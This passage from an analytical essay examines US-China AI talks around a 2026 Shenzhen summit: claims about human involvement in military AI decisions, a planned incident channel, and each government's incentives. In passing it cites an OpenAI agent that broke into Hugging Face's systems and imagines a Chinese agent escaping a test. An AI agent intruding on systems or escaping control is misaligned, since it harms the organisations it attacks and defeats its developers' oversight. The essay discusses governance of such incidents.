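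Back in Washington the next day, Trump announced that the leaders had agreed on some "joint guardrails". He also told Fox News that both men wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", but not if these would "destroy trillions of dollars of value" (Frudd, 2026, *Bessent*).

This is a noticeable change from September, when Trump dismissed guardrails. His remarks don't necessarily contradict the Euronews report, because someone can accept modest rules at home and reject an international regulator. But he didn't name any rule that he and Xi had agreed on, so his remarks show only that he had become more willing to talk about regulation.

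### Humans in military decisions

Bessent made the most specific claim about Shenzhen. On 20 November he told CNBC that the leaders had agreed humans should "always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". He added that the technology "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions". The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports that he called this one of the trip's main achievements.

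China's readout doesn't mention military decisions, and no Chinese confirmation or denial is easy to find. Xi may have agreed in private to something that his officials left out. Or Bessent may have given a military meaning to Xi's general sentence about human control, which is in the readout and is broad enough to include weapons. Until China publishes something similar, this is an American account of an agreement, so it is weaker evidence than the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons, which both governments published.

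The two halves of Bessent's description also differ in scope. If humans must be involved in "any" military decision, a ship's defences could not shoot down incoming missiles automatically, but they could if the agreement covers only "major" actions. It is also unclear what involvement means. If an AI system selects 50 targets and an officer approves the whole list in a minute, a human has been involved but has hardly controlled the decision. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, points out that neither government has explained how the agreement would work.

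On 30 September Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the use of AI and drones. Frudd also mentions two bills that Senator Mark Kelly introduced in June to preserve human judgement and accountability in war. Congress had passed neither. The new command could be compatible with what Bessent described, but no one can tell without a definition of "major".

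### What counts as an incident

In September the governments announced that they would create an incident channel but gave no date for opening it. InfoCom, a Greek technology site, noted that they also hadn't specified which incidents would justify using it or what information they would share. Just before the Shenzhen meeting, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) added that no public statement explained who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert. Accounts of the meeting don't provide these details.

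Whether the channel helps with alignment would depend on how the two governments define an incident. Stephen Wu, an investor quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, asks whether it would mean a stolen model, an intrusion that used AI or a market crash. None of these has to involve an AI system that disobeys its developers.

Specialists interviewed by VOA, an American state-funded broadcaster, suggested different thresholds. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thinks a likely trigger is an autonomous agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other online systems in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the governments to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental AI cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

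If an American company's agent broke into a Chinese company's computers, as OpenAI's agent broke into Hugging Face's, the incident would meet Triolo's test. It might not meet Chan's unless the damage was serious. A low threshold would give the governments more warning of misaligned behaviour, but it would also require companies to tell a rival country more about their failures.

The channel could be useful even if it never prevented an accident. If one country's AI agents entered sensitive infrastructure in the other, officials there might think they were under attack. Christopher LaRoche, in a Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article quoted by The Straits Times, says it is unclear how either government would persuade the other that the intrusion wasn't deliberate. A quick call could help, provided the caller knew what had happened and the other side believed the explanation.

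Triolo told VOA that each country would first need to make its large AI companies report serious incidents to their government, and then agree with the other on a threshold for sharing them. American federal law doesn't require this reporting for frontier AI, and Chinese officials had only announced a broader requirement in November. OpenAI could have told the American government about a similar break-in voluntarily, but the channel would be unreliable if it depended on voluntary reports.

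The two armed forces have made more progress in their own talks on crises. UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication* reports that a military working group on crisis communication met in Washington on 2 and 3 November, with a named official leading each side, though the Pentagon gave no details of specific agreements. Beijing suspended the older military hotline in August 2022, when the speaker of the US House of Representatives visited Taiwan, and contacts were limited even after the two countries agreed to restore it in 2023. An AI channel could fail in the same way during a political crisis, when a misunderstanding about an AI agent would be most dangerous.

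### The missing November session

By China's account, the next session of the AI dialogue was due before the end of November. No announcement that it took place, or document from it, is easy to find. The officials may have met without publicity, or the White House may have counted the leaders' conversation as the promised exchange. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) had already said that the date in the September text appeared to refer to the Shenzhen summit. If the leaders' conversation was the promised exchange, the governments exchanged views but probably did not make the detailed comparison of testing methods that Bessent had described nine days earlier.

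Expectations were low. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University told VOA that the most realistic aim was for each side to explain how it saw the risks and what it could do about them at home. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations thought that the September results might be close to the most the relationship would allow. He argued that cooperation is harder because China is near enough to the frontier to believe it can catch up. Chan, by contrast, said that Trump's confidence that America is ahead makes him more comfortable with talks. But Chan thought an arms control treaty for AI very unlikely for the foreseeable future.

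Chinese assessments are more hopeful and focus less on AI itself. The Fudan centre called the long-term prospects for cooperation "promising". In ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, said the September emphasis on working-level contacts and crisis management suggested an effort to make stable relations more durable. He was discussing the whole visit, including trade and the military. Neither assessment covers whether the talks would reduce the risk of losing control of an AI system. Part of the difference in tone may be political, because Chinese specialists have less freedom than American ones to call their leader's diplomacy disappointing.

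### Reasons to sound worried or calm

A joint statement, like a speech, is weak evidence of what leaders privately fear, because both governments have other reasons for their choice of words.

China is behind in AI and would gain if everybody slowed down, so it would have a reason to sound concerned even if its leaders thought AI was perfectly safe. It also wants a larger role in setting international rules. Three days after the Washington summit, a foreign ministry spokesman described the dialogue as an "important pathway" and called for the United Nations to have a central role in governing AI, according to Yeni Şafak. But Trump's suspicion that China simply wants to stop American progress goes further than the published evidence, since neither the September text nor the November readout includes a Chinese request for a pause or a limit on training.

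Trump has the opposite incentive. Saying that AI might escape human control would strengthen the case for rules that he thinks could cost trillions of dollars. But his administration has a reason to sound alarmed about Chinese AI, because alarm supports its restrictions on chip exports, which it tightened three days before the Shenzhen meeting. In the CNBC interview, Bessent called Chinese models "dangerous" and blamed them for any AI-based attack, which can't be right, since OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face.

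A government can sincerely fear a risk that it also benefits from warning about, but its statements are better evidence of concern when they go against its interests. Trump's acceptance of "moderate regulations" is therefore slightly better evidence than his officials' warnings about Chinese models. The equivalent for China would be a warning about its own models. If Beijing used the incident channel to report that a Chinese company's agent had escaped from a test, the report would be hard to explain as public relations, because it would give China's main rival embarrassing and perhaps useful information.
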